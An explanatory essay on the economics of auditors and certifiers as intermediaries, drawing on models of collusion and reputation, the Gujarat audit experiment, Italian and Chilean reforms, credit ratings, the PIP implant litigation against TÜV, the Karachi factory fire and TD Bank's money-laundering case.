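Economists have modelled deals between intermediaries and those they check since the 1980s. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985) adds a supervisor between the principal and the agent of the standard model. The principal wants to know how productive the agent is, and the supervisor sometimes finds proof, which it can hide but cannot fabricate. A productive agent would pay to have the proof hidden, because an agent who passes for unproductive can earn the same pay with less effort. The supervisor and the agent can therefore secretly agree to suppress it.

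To prevent the deal, the principal must reward the supervisor for proof by at least as much as the agent would pay to suppress it. This is expensive if the supervisor dislikes risk, because finding proof is partly luck and the supervisor will want higher average pay to accept an uncertain income. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) describes the best contract in Tirole's model as a compromise between preventing collusion and insuring the supervisor. The model assumes that the supervisor and the agent can trust each other to keep an illegal bargain. If they cannot, the principal can prevent collusion more cheaply.

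An agent can also pay the supervisor not to inspect at all. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and finds that the principal can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. When measurements are expensive, a supervisor who skips them saves money and also pleases the agent.

### When reputation is enough

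Unlike Tirole's principal, who can write the supervisor's contract, buyers who rely on a certificate usually cannot write the certifier's. They can punish the certifier only by ceasing to trust it. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, asks when that punishment is enough to keep the certifier honest.

In this model, a new producer arrives in each period with one good to sell, whose quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Buyers would pay exactly what the good is worth, but they learn its quality only after using it. A certifier can inspect the good at a cost c and charges the producer a fee k to announce its quality. Producers with quality above 2k buy the certificate. The rest sell without one, and buyers pay k for an uncertified good because that is the average quality of uncertified goods.

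The certifier can also sell a top rating without inspecting anything. A producer with a bad good would pay up to 1 − k for it, the difference between the price with a top rating and the price without a certificate. A dollar of bribe may be worth only λ dollars to the certifier, because it may have to arrive in an awkward form such as extra consulting work. After a false rating, buyers discover the true quality and never trust the certifier again. Strausz's condition for honesty, rearranged, is

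[δ / (1 − δ)] × (1 − 2k)(k − c) ≥ λ(1 − k)

Here δ is the value today of a dollar earned in the next period. The left side is the value of all future honest profits, and the right side is the value of the largest bribe.

A certifier with more future customers has more to lose by being dishonest. Suppose inspection costs nothing, bribes keep their full value and the certifier charges its most profitable fee, which is 1/4. A sole certifier stays honest if it values a dollar in the next period at 86 cents or more. If two certifiers split the same customers at the same fee, each has half as much to lose, and the threshold rises to 92 cents. Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards monopoly. He also finds that honesty may require a fee higher than the most profitable one, although in this example the higher fee lowers the threshold by less than half a cent.

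All of this depends on buyers discovering every false certificate. They may well do so with a film or a toaster, but someone who buys a shirt will never learn what the textile mill put into the river. Even where buyers find out, a false rating is worth more to a dishonest client when the certifier publishes detailed ratings. Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that less precise ratings reduce the threat of capture by limiting the bribes producers will offer.

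After the subprime mortgage crisis, critics accused credit rating agencies of having been too generous to complex securities. The agencies replied with the reputation argument, saying that laxity would have been too dangerous for their good name. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tests this defence in a model where investors are unsure whether an agency is committed to honesty and judge it by how the securities it rated perform. Reputation keeps the agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If those products are its main business, it is sometimes too lax. In terms of the truthful-reporting condition, honesty requires V to be large compared with F.

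The balance can also change over time. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, point out that the value of a reputation depends on fee income and default rates, among other things. In a boom, agencies have more fee income to lose, and few securities default, so a generous rating is less likely to embarrass the agency that gave it.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether different incentives would produce honest audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution.

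The scheme had strict safeguards on paper. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But it gave the reports only a cursory review because it considered them too unreliable to use. Plants that reported a payment had spent about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

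The researchers worked with the board to change the system for 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random, and left the other 240 under the old rules. The experiment ran for two years and combined four changes.

| Change | How it worked | Likely effect on the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers chose each plant's auditor | Removes future fees lost by honesty (F) |
| Central payment | A common fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) per audit | Covers the cost of real measurements, and the plant cannot tie payment to the result |
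| Back-checks | Engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of readings, unannounced, usually within about two weeks | Raises the chance of discovery (p) |
| Accuracy pay, second year only | Auditors earned 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how well their readings matched the back-checks | Makes inaccuracy costly (S) |

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges re-measure a sample of plants that were still under the old system. Of the auditors' readings, 29 per cent falsely showed a plant as compliant. Many of these false readings fell just inside the legal limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73 per cent of plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range.

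Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent, though auditors still reported too many particle readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants covered by the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audit visit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Honest audits probably gave the dirtiest plants a reason to clean up because the board already punished the worst polluters severely when it had evidence. When its inspectors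 found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10 per cent of the time, but above ten times the limit it did so more than 70 per cent of the time.

The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. A few control plants had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They believe the extreme readings were genuine because the same plants had a record of violations. They tentatively estimate the reform's gross cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

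### Which of the four changes mattered

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If pay rose without back-checks, an auditor could take the extra money and carry on as before. Even with back-checks, plants that still chose their own auditors could look for one known to be lenient.

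Two findings give clues about the separate effects. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed that year could have caused the rise. They also found tentative signs that auditors under the old system reported more accurately after one of their plants had an unexpected back-check.

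An Italian reform came closer to testing the effect of assignment alone. Mayors used to choose the professional auditors who must examine their towns' budgets. The reform, adopted in 2011, replaced the mayor's choice with a random draw as each auditor's term expired, so some towns switched years before others. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that had switched with those still waiting. Towns with randomly drawn auditors repaid 9 per cent more debt and increased their budget surpluses by 8 per cent. They did this by collecting more property tax, without cutting spending.

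The Italian results also help isolate F. Under the old system, a mayor could reappoint an auditor for a second term, and 57 per cent of auditors were in their second term. First-term auditors could lose reappointment by annoying the mayor, so they had much more at stake than second-term auditors. The reform made a bigger difference in towns where the last auditor chosen by the mayor had been in a first term, as the truthful-reporting condition would predict.

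Besides the change in assignment, almost 14,000 new auditors joined Italy's pool, and most of the improvement in small towns came in those that drew a newcomer. Larger towns could draw only experienced auditors and also improved, so the newcomers cannot explain the whole effect. The study also measures the health of town budgets rather than the accuracy of audit reports. Still, it is good evidence that taking the choice of auditor away from the client can help even without an accuracy bonus like Gujarat's.

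### What India did next

Gujarat adopted much of the package in January 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, reports that software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the match. Plants pay a fixed fee for the audit. *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms*, by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, adds that experts recheck the auditors' work. Neither account mentions an accuracy bonus, and J-PAL gives no figures for audit accuracy since the reform. The two-year experiment was also too short to show whether back-checkers would eventually collude with auditors, a risk that Duflo and colleagues raise.

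The national government has since copied part of the idea. In its Environment Audit Rules, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires auditors to be assigned to projects at random and bars them from having financial ties to the businesses they audit. It leaves the amount and method of payment to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules do not address conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid. A provision that may matter more includes among the auditors' duties audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the business itself. If businesses can use that provision to pick their own auditors, it will undo much of the benefit of random assignment.

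### Shopping for a pass: vehicle emissions tests

Competition increases F because a disappointed client can go elsewhere. Many American states, for example, license private garages to test vehicle emissions, and a garage that fails a car risks losing the car owner's repair business, which can be worth far more than the test fee.

The condition needs adjusting here because drivers want a pass. In Strausz's model, customers leave a certifier they catch lying, but a garage known for leniency may attract drivers. If it does, discovery by customers makes V negative, and only the state has a reason to punish the garage.

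*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. New garages, which had few regular customers, were the most likely to respond to competition with leniency. Competition had a larger effect on cars built before 1996, whose tests were easier to manipulate. A mechanic could make a temporary adjustment to an older car or even test a different one, while newer cars reported faults through an onboard computer. Because the effect varied in this way, cleaner cars in busy areas do not easily explain the pattern.

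In New York, however, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) calculate in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* that an additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, from a base of 93 per cent. They argue that the market was already so competitive that one more garage made little difference. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions standards, over half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately, which is consistent with widespread leniency.

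Chile offered a better test because many of its local markets had only one inspection company, and the government decided when to admit another. Barahona and colleagues followed more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles. When a competitor entered, the chance of passing at the existing company rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate on the emissions part alone rose from 90 to about 95 per cent, so the failure rate roughly halved. The effect was strongest where a monopoly ended. Existing companies began to pass more vehicles two quarters before the competitor opened, perhaps to build a reputation for easy inspections.

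The researchers also report that air pollution rose by about 20 per cent after a competitor entered. This rise is harder to attribute to the inspections, because the government added competitors mainly in response to growing numbers of vehicles, which also cause more pollution. The result for pass rates is more convincing because it comes from comparing the same vehicles and companies before and after entry.

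Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each local market to a single company, chosen by competitive tender. Unlike random assignment, this removes F by leaving an unhappy driver no other company to switch to. They note that Ireland, Portugal and Spain already use such monopolies. Alternatively, a government could keep several companies, assign each driver to one, and tax switching.

Monopoly also has drawbacks when customers want detailed information. The economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed that a monopoly certifier may profit most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard, while competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, likewise find that a profit-maximising monopolist limits how much new information it gathers about quality. These results matter less for an emissions test, where the state needs only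 a pass or fail.

### Credit ratings paid for by issuers

Bond rating agencies once earned their money from investors. Around 1970, the large American agencies began charging the issuers, the companies and governments whose bonds they rated. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974, which created a natural comparison between an agency paid by issuers and one still paid by investors.

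Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's also began to charge issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated among bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or had weaker credit, where the temptation to please the issuer was strongest. The comparison covers only two agencies, and higher ratings are not necessarily wrong, but any explanation other than a wish to please issuers would have to account for both the timing of the increase and its concentration in these bonds.

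More recent comparisons have found similar results. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

Competition also seems to have made ratings more generous. Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of Fitch as a competitor to Moody's and Standard & Poor's. According to Bennett and colleagues' summary, Fitch's entry raised ratings and gave the market less accurate information. This fits both Strausz's result that splitting a market weakens the reason to protect a reputation and the simpler explanation that issuers had another agency to turn to.

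Ratings can be biased even if every agency is honest. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, argue that reputation keeps issuer-paid ratings sound, and they blame the industry's failures more on regulators' reliance on ratings. But they acknowledge that issuers can distort the picture by not publishing every rating they buy. Suppose each honest rating has a one in five chance of being too high by mistake. An issuer that buys three independent ratings has a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting at least one that is too high, and it can publish that one and hide the others. Assigning agencies at random or requiring issuers to publish every rating they buy would prevent this.

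### The case for letting clients pay

Making the firms that create the risk pay for audits costs taxpayers less than using public funds. Gujarat's experiment used money raised for research, which a permanent scheme cannot count on. These are good reasons to make clients pay, but clients can pay without choosing the auditor. Under Gujarat's 2015 rules, plants pay a fixed amount and have no say in which auditor receives it. Mathis and colleagues proposed a similar "platform-pays" system for credit ratings, in which a trading platform would stand between the issuer and the rating agency.

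Access is a better reason to let clients choose. A company may be more open with an auditor it trusts, and an auditor who comes back every year knows where to look. A random draw can send someone who has never seen the business. In a later version of the Italian study, Vannutelli found that the reform worked better where the assigned auditors had more expertise, so independent auditors still need to know the work. A regulator can limit this problem by drawing from a pool of specialists and assigning them for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial audits, where learning a client's books takes time. The law can also provide some of the access that a company would give an auditor it trusts. India's 2025 rules give government-assigned auditors a right to enter a site, take samples and see documents.

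A more theoretical argument starts from the fact that a seller usually knows more about its product than a buyer does. *Certification in Concentrated Markets* (Stahl and Strausz, 2012) shows that society is better off when the seller, rather than the buyer, asks for certification, because a seller with a good product can then use the certificate to prove its quality. That makes sense for a voluntary quality label but has little bearing on a compulsory pollution audit, since a plant that must have an audit proves nothing by buying one. The argument also considers only who asks for the certificate and leaves aside the danger that the seller will pick a lenient certifier.

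Defenders of client choice rely most heavily on the argument that intermediaries want to protect their reputations. Strausz observed that known cases of capture are relatively rare and took this as a sign that certifiers generally resist it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the scandal over its approval of Enron's false accounts, which gave other auditors a strong warning. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy earned higher fees. Yet auditors there falsely reported nearly three in ten pollution readings as compliant, and the extent of this became clear only when the researchers took second measurements. The small number of known capture cases could therefore reflect either honest auditing or a lack of checking.

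Reputation is the most effective check on intermediaries where the people who rely on their reports can discover errors and take their business elsewhere. It is weak where the harm falls on outsiders, or where the client wants leniency and the regulator rarely checks. In those cases, the evidence from Gujarat, Italy and Chile favours no longer letting clients choose their intermediaries, even if they still pay them.

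Such reforms are hard to pass and keep, because auditors and their clients may both prefer the old arrangement. After Enron, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but the reform law that followed did not require it. In December 2019, large Italian towns used budget negotiations with the national government to win back the right to choose the heads of their audit committees.

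## What certifiers look at and what they miss

An auditor with no reason to please its client can still certify a dangerous product, because it can report only what it finds. Its findings depend on how someone turned a safety goal into a list of checks and how the auditor carries them out.

### From a safety aim to a certificate

Patients want breast implants that won't rupture or cause inflammation. A factory inspector cannot observe this, because an implant may fail years after it leaves the factory. Rule-makers therefore replace the aim with conditions a factory can meet, such as an approved design and filling, and a quality system, which is a set of written procedures for buying materials, making the product and handling complaints. These conditions don't cover dangers the rule-makers did not foresee.

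The certifier then breaks the conditions into items that an auditor can answer with yes or no. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes the checklist of a large company that audits working conditions in factories. Its 28 items on health and safety include eight on toilets and five on fire safety. A locked exit and a poorly stocked first-aid box each count as one violation, so anyone who sees only the total cannot tell which one a factory has.

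Auditors miss more information during the visit because they have little time and check only samples. If 5 per cent of a factory's production records show a fault, an auditor who reads 20 of them at random has a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If the factory has falsified those records, even reading all of them may reveal nothing. Factories often have several weeks' notice of an audit, which gives them time to fix or hide problems. The certificate shows only that the factory passed, so the buyer can't tell from it which records the auditor read or which rooms they entered.

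A certificate can therefore miss a violation because nobody asked the auditor to look for it, because the auditor could not see it, or because the auditor saw it and preferred not to report it. The chance that a violation comes to light is

(chance that the checks cover it) × (chance that the auditor sees it, if covered) × (chance that the auditor reports it, if seen)

If each of these is 80 per cent, the certifier reports only about half of all violations. Because the terms multiply, improving one helps little when another is close to zero. Gujarat's back-checks gave auditors a reason to report honestly, but they could not have revealed a pollutant that the audit did not measure.

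### Why certifiers prefer to check systems

Inspection firms favour paper checks partly because they cost less. Galland (2017), in *Big Third-Party Certifiers and the Construction of Transnational Regulation*, also points to the largest firms' networks of subsidiaries in many countries. These firms advise regulators to write rules about management systems, which suit such networks. An auditor can examine purchasing procedures in much the same way at an implant factory and a toy factory, so a global firm can train its staff once and send whoever is nearest. Product testing, by contrast, requires different specialists and laboratories for silicone and for toys.

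System checks are also useful because a sound purchasing procedure protects every batch, whereas cutting open a few implants reveals little about next year's production. But an auditor who checks a system relies heavily on the manufacturer's own records, so the method works worst with dishonest manufacturers, which most need checking.

Customers may not pressure certifiers to return to field inspections. Barnett argues in *Intermediaries Revisited* that even well-established certifiers let quality slip, because users find it costly to switch and a new rival needs time to earn a reputation. Users will eventually leave if quality falls too far, but until then a certifier can save money by inspecting less closely.

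### The silicone that PIP did not buy

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, needed the CE mark to sell its breast implants in the European Union. The mark shows that a product meets EU rules, and PIP needed approval from a notified body to use it. Notified bodies are certifiers, often private companies, that member states authorise to assess medical devices. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German firm.

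TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times over the next ten years. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also reviewed the design file, and in March 2004 it certified a design that specified a medical-grade gel from the American supplier NuSil. By then PIP had been secretly filling implants with an unapproved industrial silicone for more than a year.

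The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, recounts that PIP's staff deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from the company's purchasing database and, when they learned that an audit was coming, hid the gel itself. But they did not record fake purchases of the approved gel in place of the real ones they had stopped making. In 2004 PIP bought no approved gel, yet it made about 20,000 implants to the design that required it. TÜV's auditors visited that November and checked the purchasing department.

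A public inspector uncovered the fraud more than five years later. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) reports that French regulators visited PIP in March 2010 because complaints about the implants had increased and the company's answers were inconsistent. They found the industrial silicone and stopped sales. According to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017), the scandal affected some 300,000 women in 65 countries. PIP went into liquidation, so many of them sought compensation from TÜV.

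### What the rules asked of TÜV

The EU directive then in force required notified bodies to inspect manufacturers periodically. It allowed them to visit unannounced and to carry out tests, but did not generally require either.

In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland defends itself by saying that its role was to verify procedures, not to test finished products. PIP gave TÜV's auditors extensive false documentation, and the French criminal courts found that TÜV was itself a victim of the fraud.

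In court, TÜV also argued that the missing purchases were much harder to notice than they seem in hindsight. An auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel from everything PIP bought, including other NuSil silicones, and compare them with the number of implants made with that gel, allowing for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV said that nobody would do this without a reason for suspicion, and that the complaints did not provide one. It cited a report by French health authorities in which the rupture rate of PIP's gel implants was about 0.04 per cent from 2002 to 2007, in line with other manufacturers, and rose only at the end of 2009.

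This is a good answer to the claim that TÜV should have analysed the gel or suspected fraud from the early complaints, but it is less convincing about the purchase records. The auditors were already reviewing PIP's purchasing, and a year without an order for the main ingredient is easier to spot than a modest shortfall. Old stock might have explained the gap, but the auditors could have asked to see it, or asked NuSil how much it had delivered.

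A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV for €40,000. Mezher (2017), in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*, reports that a German appeal court rejected her claim, ruling that TÜV's work was not meant to protect patients. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court what the directive required.

In February 2017 the EU Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look through a manufacturer's business records. But once they had evidence that a device might break the rules, they had to take all necessary steps. The court also held that their work was meant to protect patients, and it left national law to decide when a patient could claim damages. Some news reports overstated the judgment by saying that it had cleared TÜV.

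Under the judgment, a certifier had to examine business records only if it had evidence of a problem, but in the PIP case the best evidence against PIP was in those records. A certifier that did fewer checks would therefore find less evidence that required it to examine the records.

### Ten years of conflicting rulings

French courts disagreed for a decade about whether TÜV should have suspected something.

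| Date | Court | Outcome for TÜV |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not liable, reversing the 2013 ruling |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court, in a new case | Liable |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | 2015 ruling overturned and case sent to Paris |
| January 2021 | Versailles appeal court | Not liable |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Liable, confirming the 2017 rulings |
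| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable from September 2006 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Fault upheld, but damages sent to Lyon for a new decision |

When the 2015 ruling reversed the earlier decision in TÜV's favour, hundreds of women who had brought claims had to pay back money they had received, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

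The rulings of early 2021 show the disagreement most clearly. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021), the Versailles court held that TÜV had received no sign that the implants broke the rules and had responded properly to what it knew. Four weeks later, the Aix court held that TÜV should have compared the gel PIP bought with the implants it made. According to the court's summary, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021), the mismatch should have led TÜV to make surprise inspections, which would have exposed the fraud. The court accepted claims from 13,456 women and confirmed a first payment of €3,000 to each, about €40 million in total. It rejected the claims of another 6,205 women who had not shown that they had the certified model.

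The Paris court based its ruling on a wider set of warning signs, including recurrent faults in how PIP sterilised its products and handled complaints. It also found that auditors from TÜV's French subsidiary had played down the problems they recorded and recommended that PIP keep its approval. The same subsidiary managed PIP's commercial relations with TÜV, including the certifier's fees. This part of the failure looks more like client capture, and PIP's lies do not explain it.

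In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, care and vigilance. It avoided the difficulty left by the EU judgment by noting that the auditors admitted checking the purchasing records, so they had the evidence whether or not the directive required them to look for it. But the court set aside the Aix court's award because that court had blamed TÜV for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began. It also rejected September 2006 as the start of TÜV's liability in the Paris case, since the records had shown the gap by 2004.

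Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reported that the courts had definitively confirmed TÜV's liability. TÜV called the decisions another step in the dispute and noted that the Lyon court's judgments could be appealed again. In the Aix case, the finding of fault is final but the compensation is not. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two more Cour de cassation rulings, from January and June 2024, that also held the certifier could be liable. In Germany, by contrast, the last claim definitively failed, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants*.

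Individual payments can be much larger than the first €3,000. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reported awards to 13 women that averaged €16,555. But a penalty that depends on the country and arrives more than a decade late gives an auditor little reason to inspect more carefully on the next visit.

### A certificate before the fire

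On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, killed about 260 people. A few weeks earlier the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a voluntary standard for working conditions. *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan*, a report by ECCHR, a legal organisation that works with the victims' families, says RINA had subcontracted the audit to a firm in Karachi. Social Accountability International, the non-profit that oversees the standard, had accredited RINA.

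The building had barred windows and only one open exit, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*. SA8000 covers health and safety, and Short and colleagues describe locked exits and barred windows as clear violations of the standard. RINA therefore could not claim, as TÜV did, that the rules had not required it to check for the hazard.

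Concealment may explain some of what the auditors missed. One worker told the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, that the factory installed fire extinguishers only on days when auditors came. A manager can also unlock a door for the day of an audit. Bars on windows are much harder to hide, so the auditors either did not look properly or chose not to report what they saw, and it is unclear from accounts of the fire which happened.

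Just Style's *Auditing firm RINA defends actions over fatal Ali Enterprises fire* (2018) reported that RINA has defended its work. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* says that after months of mediation the company refused to sign an agreement to pay the families and improve its audits. Social Accountability International investigated the subcontractor, arranged unannounced fire inspections at its other certified factories in Pakistan and temporarily stopped issuing certificates. ECCHR considers these steps necessary but hardly sufficient. Social Accountability International could also have taken them before the fire, and had particular reason to because of the long chain between it and the factory.

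### Which auditors record more violations

A disaster reveals one bad audit but gives little evidence about ordinary ones. Short and colleagues studied 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Most of the factories made clothes, accessories, electronics or toys. The researchers compared audits of the same factory by different teams, so lasting differences between factories do not explain the results. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

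| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer (8%) |
| The team includes someone who has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | Nearly 0.5 more (7%) |
| The best-trained member has taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
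| The audit is unannounced | 0.2 more, not statistically significant |

Teams with longer-serving auditors also recorded more violations, though each extra year added less. A graduate degree made no clear difference, which suggests that job-specific training, such as how to spot a falsified payroll, helps more than general education.

The auditing company said it assigned staff mainly by language and availability, so it probably did not send stricter teams to factories that had become worse. But the study counts recorded violations and, unlike the Gujarat experiment, has no second measurement to show which audits were right. A team that records more violations may be more observant or just fussier. A returning auditor may have grown friendly with the managers, or may miss new problems by checking the same things as last time.

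The results for women may reflect what auditors are able to see. Auditors told the researchers that most workers in these factories were women, most managers were men, and the workers spoke more openly to female auditors. Violations such as harassment leave little trace in the files, so auditors may learn of them only if someone tells them. ISEAL's *'Good intentions are not enough'* cites an analysis of 235,000 violations found in factory audits over three years, of which only 935, or 0.4 per cent, were specific to gender. It seems more likely that audits seldom uncover such violations than that they are rare.

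Most of these differences are small. If the effects add up, a buyer that pays for the audit directly, sends a mixed team and changes the auditors each time could expect one or two more recorded violations per visit. Those changes are cheap, but they would not help auditors catch the most serious danger if the checklist left it out.

### What the EU changed after PIP

The EU tightened its rules for notified bodies in 2013 and replaced the old directive with the Medical Device Regulation in 2017. Taylor Wessing notes that the new law made unannounced audits compulsory and increased member states' supervision of certifiers. Certifiers must make a surprise visit at least once every five years and, during the visit, test samples of the product or check samples from production. A joint team of experts from the European Commission and other member states also helps assess a certifier before its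 home country can authorise it, which makes it harder for a country to be lenient with its own certifiers.

These rules would probably have caught PIP. Its fraud lasted more than seven years, so it would have had at least one surprise visit, and its staff hid the gel only when they knew auditors were coming. The reform does much less about an auditor's reluctance to report, because manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies.

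It is less clear how much unannounced audits help in general. In the factories that Short and colleagues studied, the difference between announced and unannounced audits was small enough to be due to chance. That result may not carry over to medical devices. A factory cannot raise its wages or rebuild its toilets in the few weeks before an audit, so notice makes little difference to those violations. But a device maker can move drums of silicone in an afternoon. Surprise should matter most for violations that are easy to hide and quick to resume.

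The stricter system has also been slow. Manufacturers needed new certificates for devices already on the market, and the notified bodies lacked the capacity to issue them in time. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for many of these devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, to prevent shortages in hospitals. Until then, manufacturers can keep selling many of them on certificates issued under the directive that governed PIP.

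## Punishing the intermediary: banks and money laundering

Notified bodies rarely pay heavily for the frauds they miss, but banks sometimes do. American law requires banks to look for money laundering by their customers, and a bank that doesn't can owe billions of dollars in penalties. In the three-party model, the government is the regulator, the bank is the intermediary and the customer is the target. Penalties give the bank a reason to look, but they also affect what it reports and which customers it will serve.

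### What banks must do

Money laundering means moving the proceeds of crime so that they appear lawful. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress has strengthened several times, requires banks to help the government detect it. A bank must establish who its customers are and, if a customer is a company, who owns it. It must also file a currency transaction report on any cash transaction above $10,000. Launderers split their money into smaller deposits to avoid these reports, so since 1996 banks have also had to file suspicious activity reports, for example on a run of deposits just below $10,000.

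These reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury that passes them to investigators. The rules deliberately leave "suspicious" vague so that launderers cannot learn exactly what to avoid. Banks usually use software to generate alerts about unusual transactions, and staff decide which ones to report. *Dirty Money*, by Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, cites a 2018 survey in which banks reported only about 4 per cent of these alerts.

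Each bank must also run a compliance programme. Its four traditional parts are internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing (FinCEN, 2026). Similar duties apply to ten other kinds of business, including casinos, insurers and jewel dealers.

Banks in this system are mainly informants, unlike the banks that cut off spammers' card payments. A bank should turn away a customer whose identity it cannot establish, and it may close an account after repeated reports, but filing a report does not generally oblige it to stop serving the customer.

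### TD Bank's flat budget

Without penalties, a bank would have little reason to look for money laundering. A launderer's deposits earn the bank money, monitoring costs money, and most of the harm from laundering falls on people who are not the bank's customers. Reputation does little to correct this, because ordinary depositors cannot see how well a bank screens other people, and criminals prefer one that screens badly.

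TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the Bank Secrecy Act. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), executives enforced a "flat cost paradigm", under which the budget could not grow from year to year even as profits and risks did. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank did not monitor 92 per cent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion.

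Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts. One deposited large amounts of cash and gave employees gift cards worth over $57,000 to keep the transactions going. Five employees helped another network by issuing dozens of ATM cards, which the launderers used to withdraw money in Colombia. One manager emailed another about one of the schemes, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL" (Fortune, 2024).

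The bank agreed to pay $3.1 billion in penalties, including $1.89 billion to the Justice Department, and regulators capped the size of its American retail business. Federal regulators and the bank's own auditors had repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring, which barely changed between 2014 and 2022. The chance of discovery was high, but for years the bank faced only minor consequences when problems were found.

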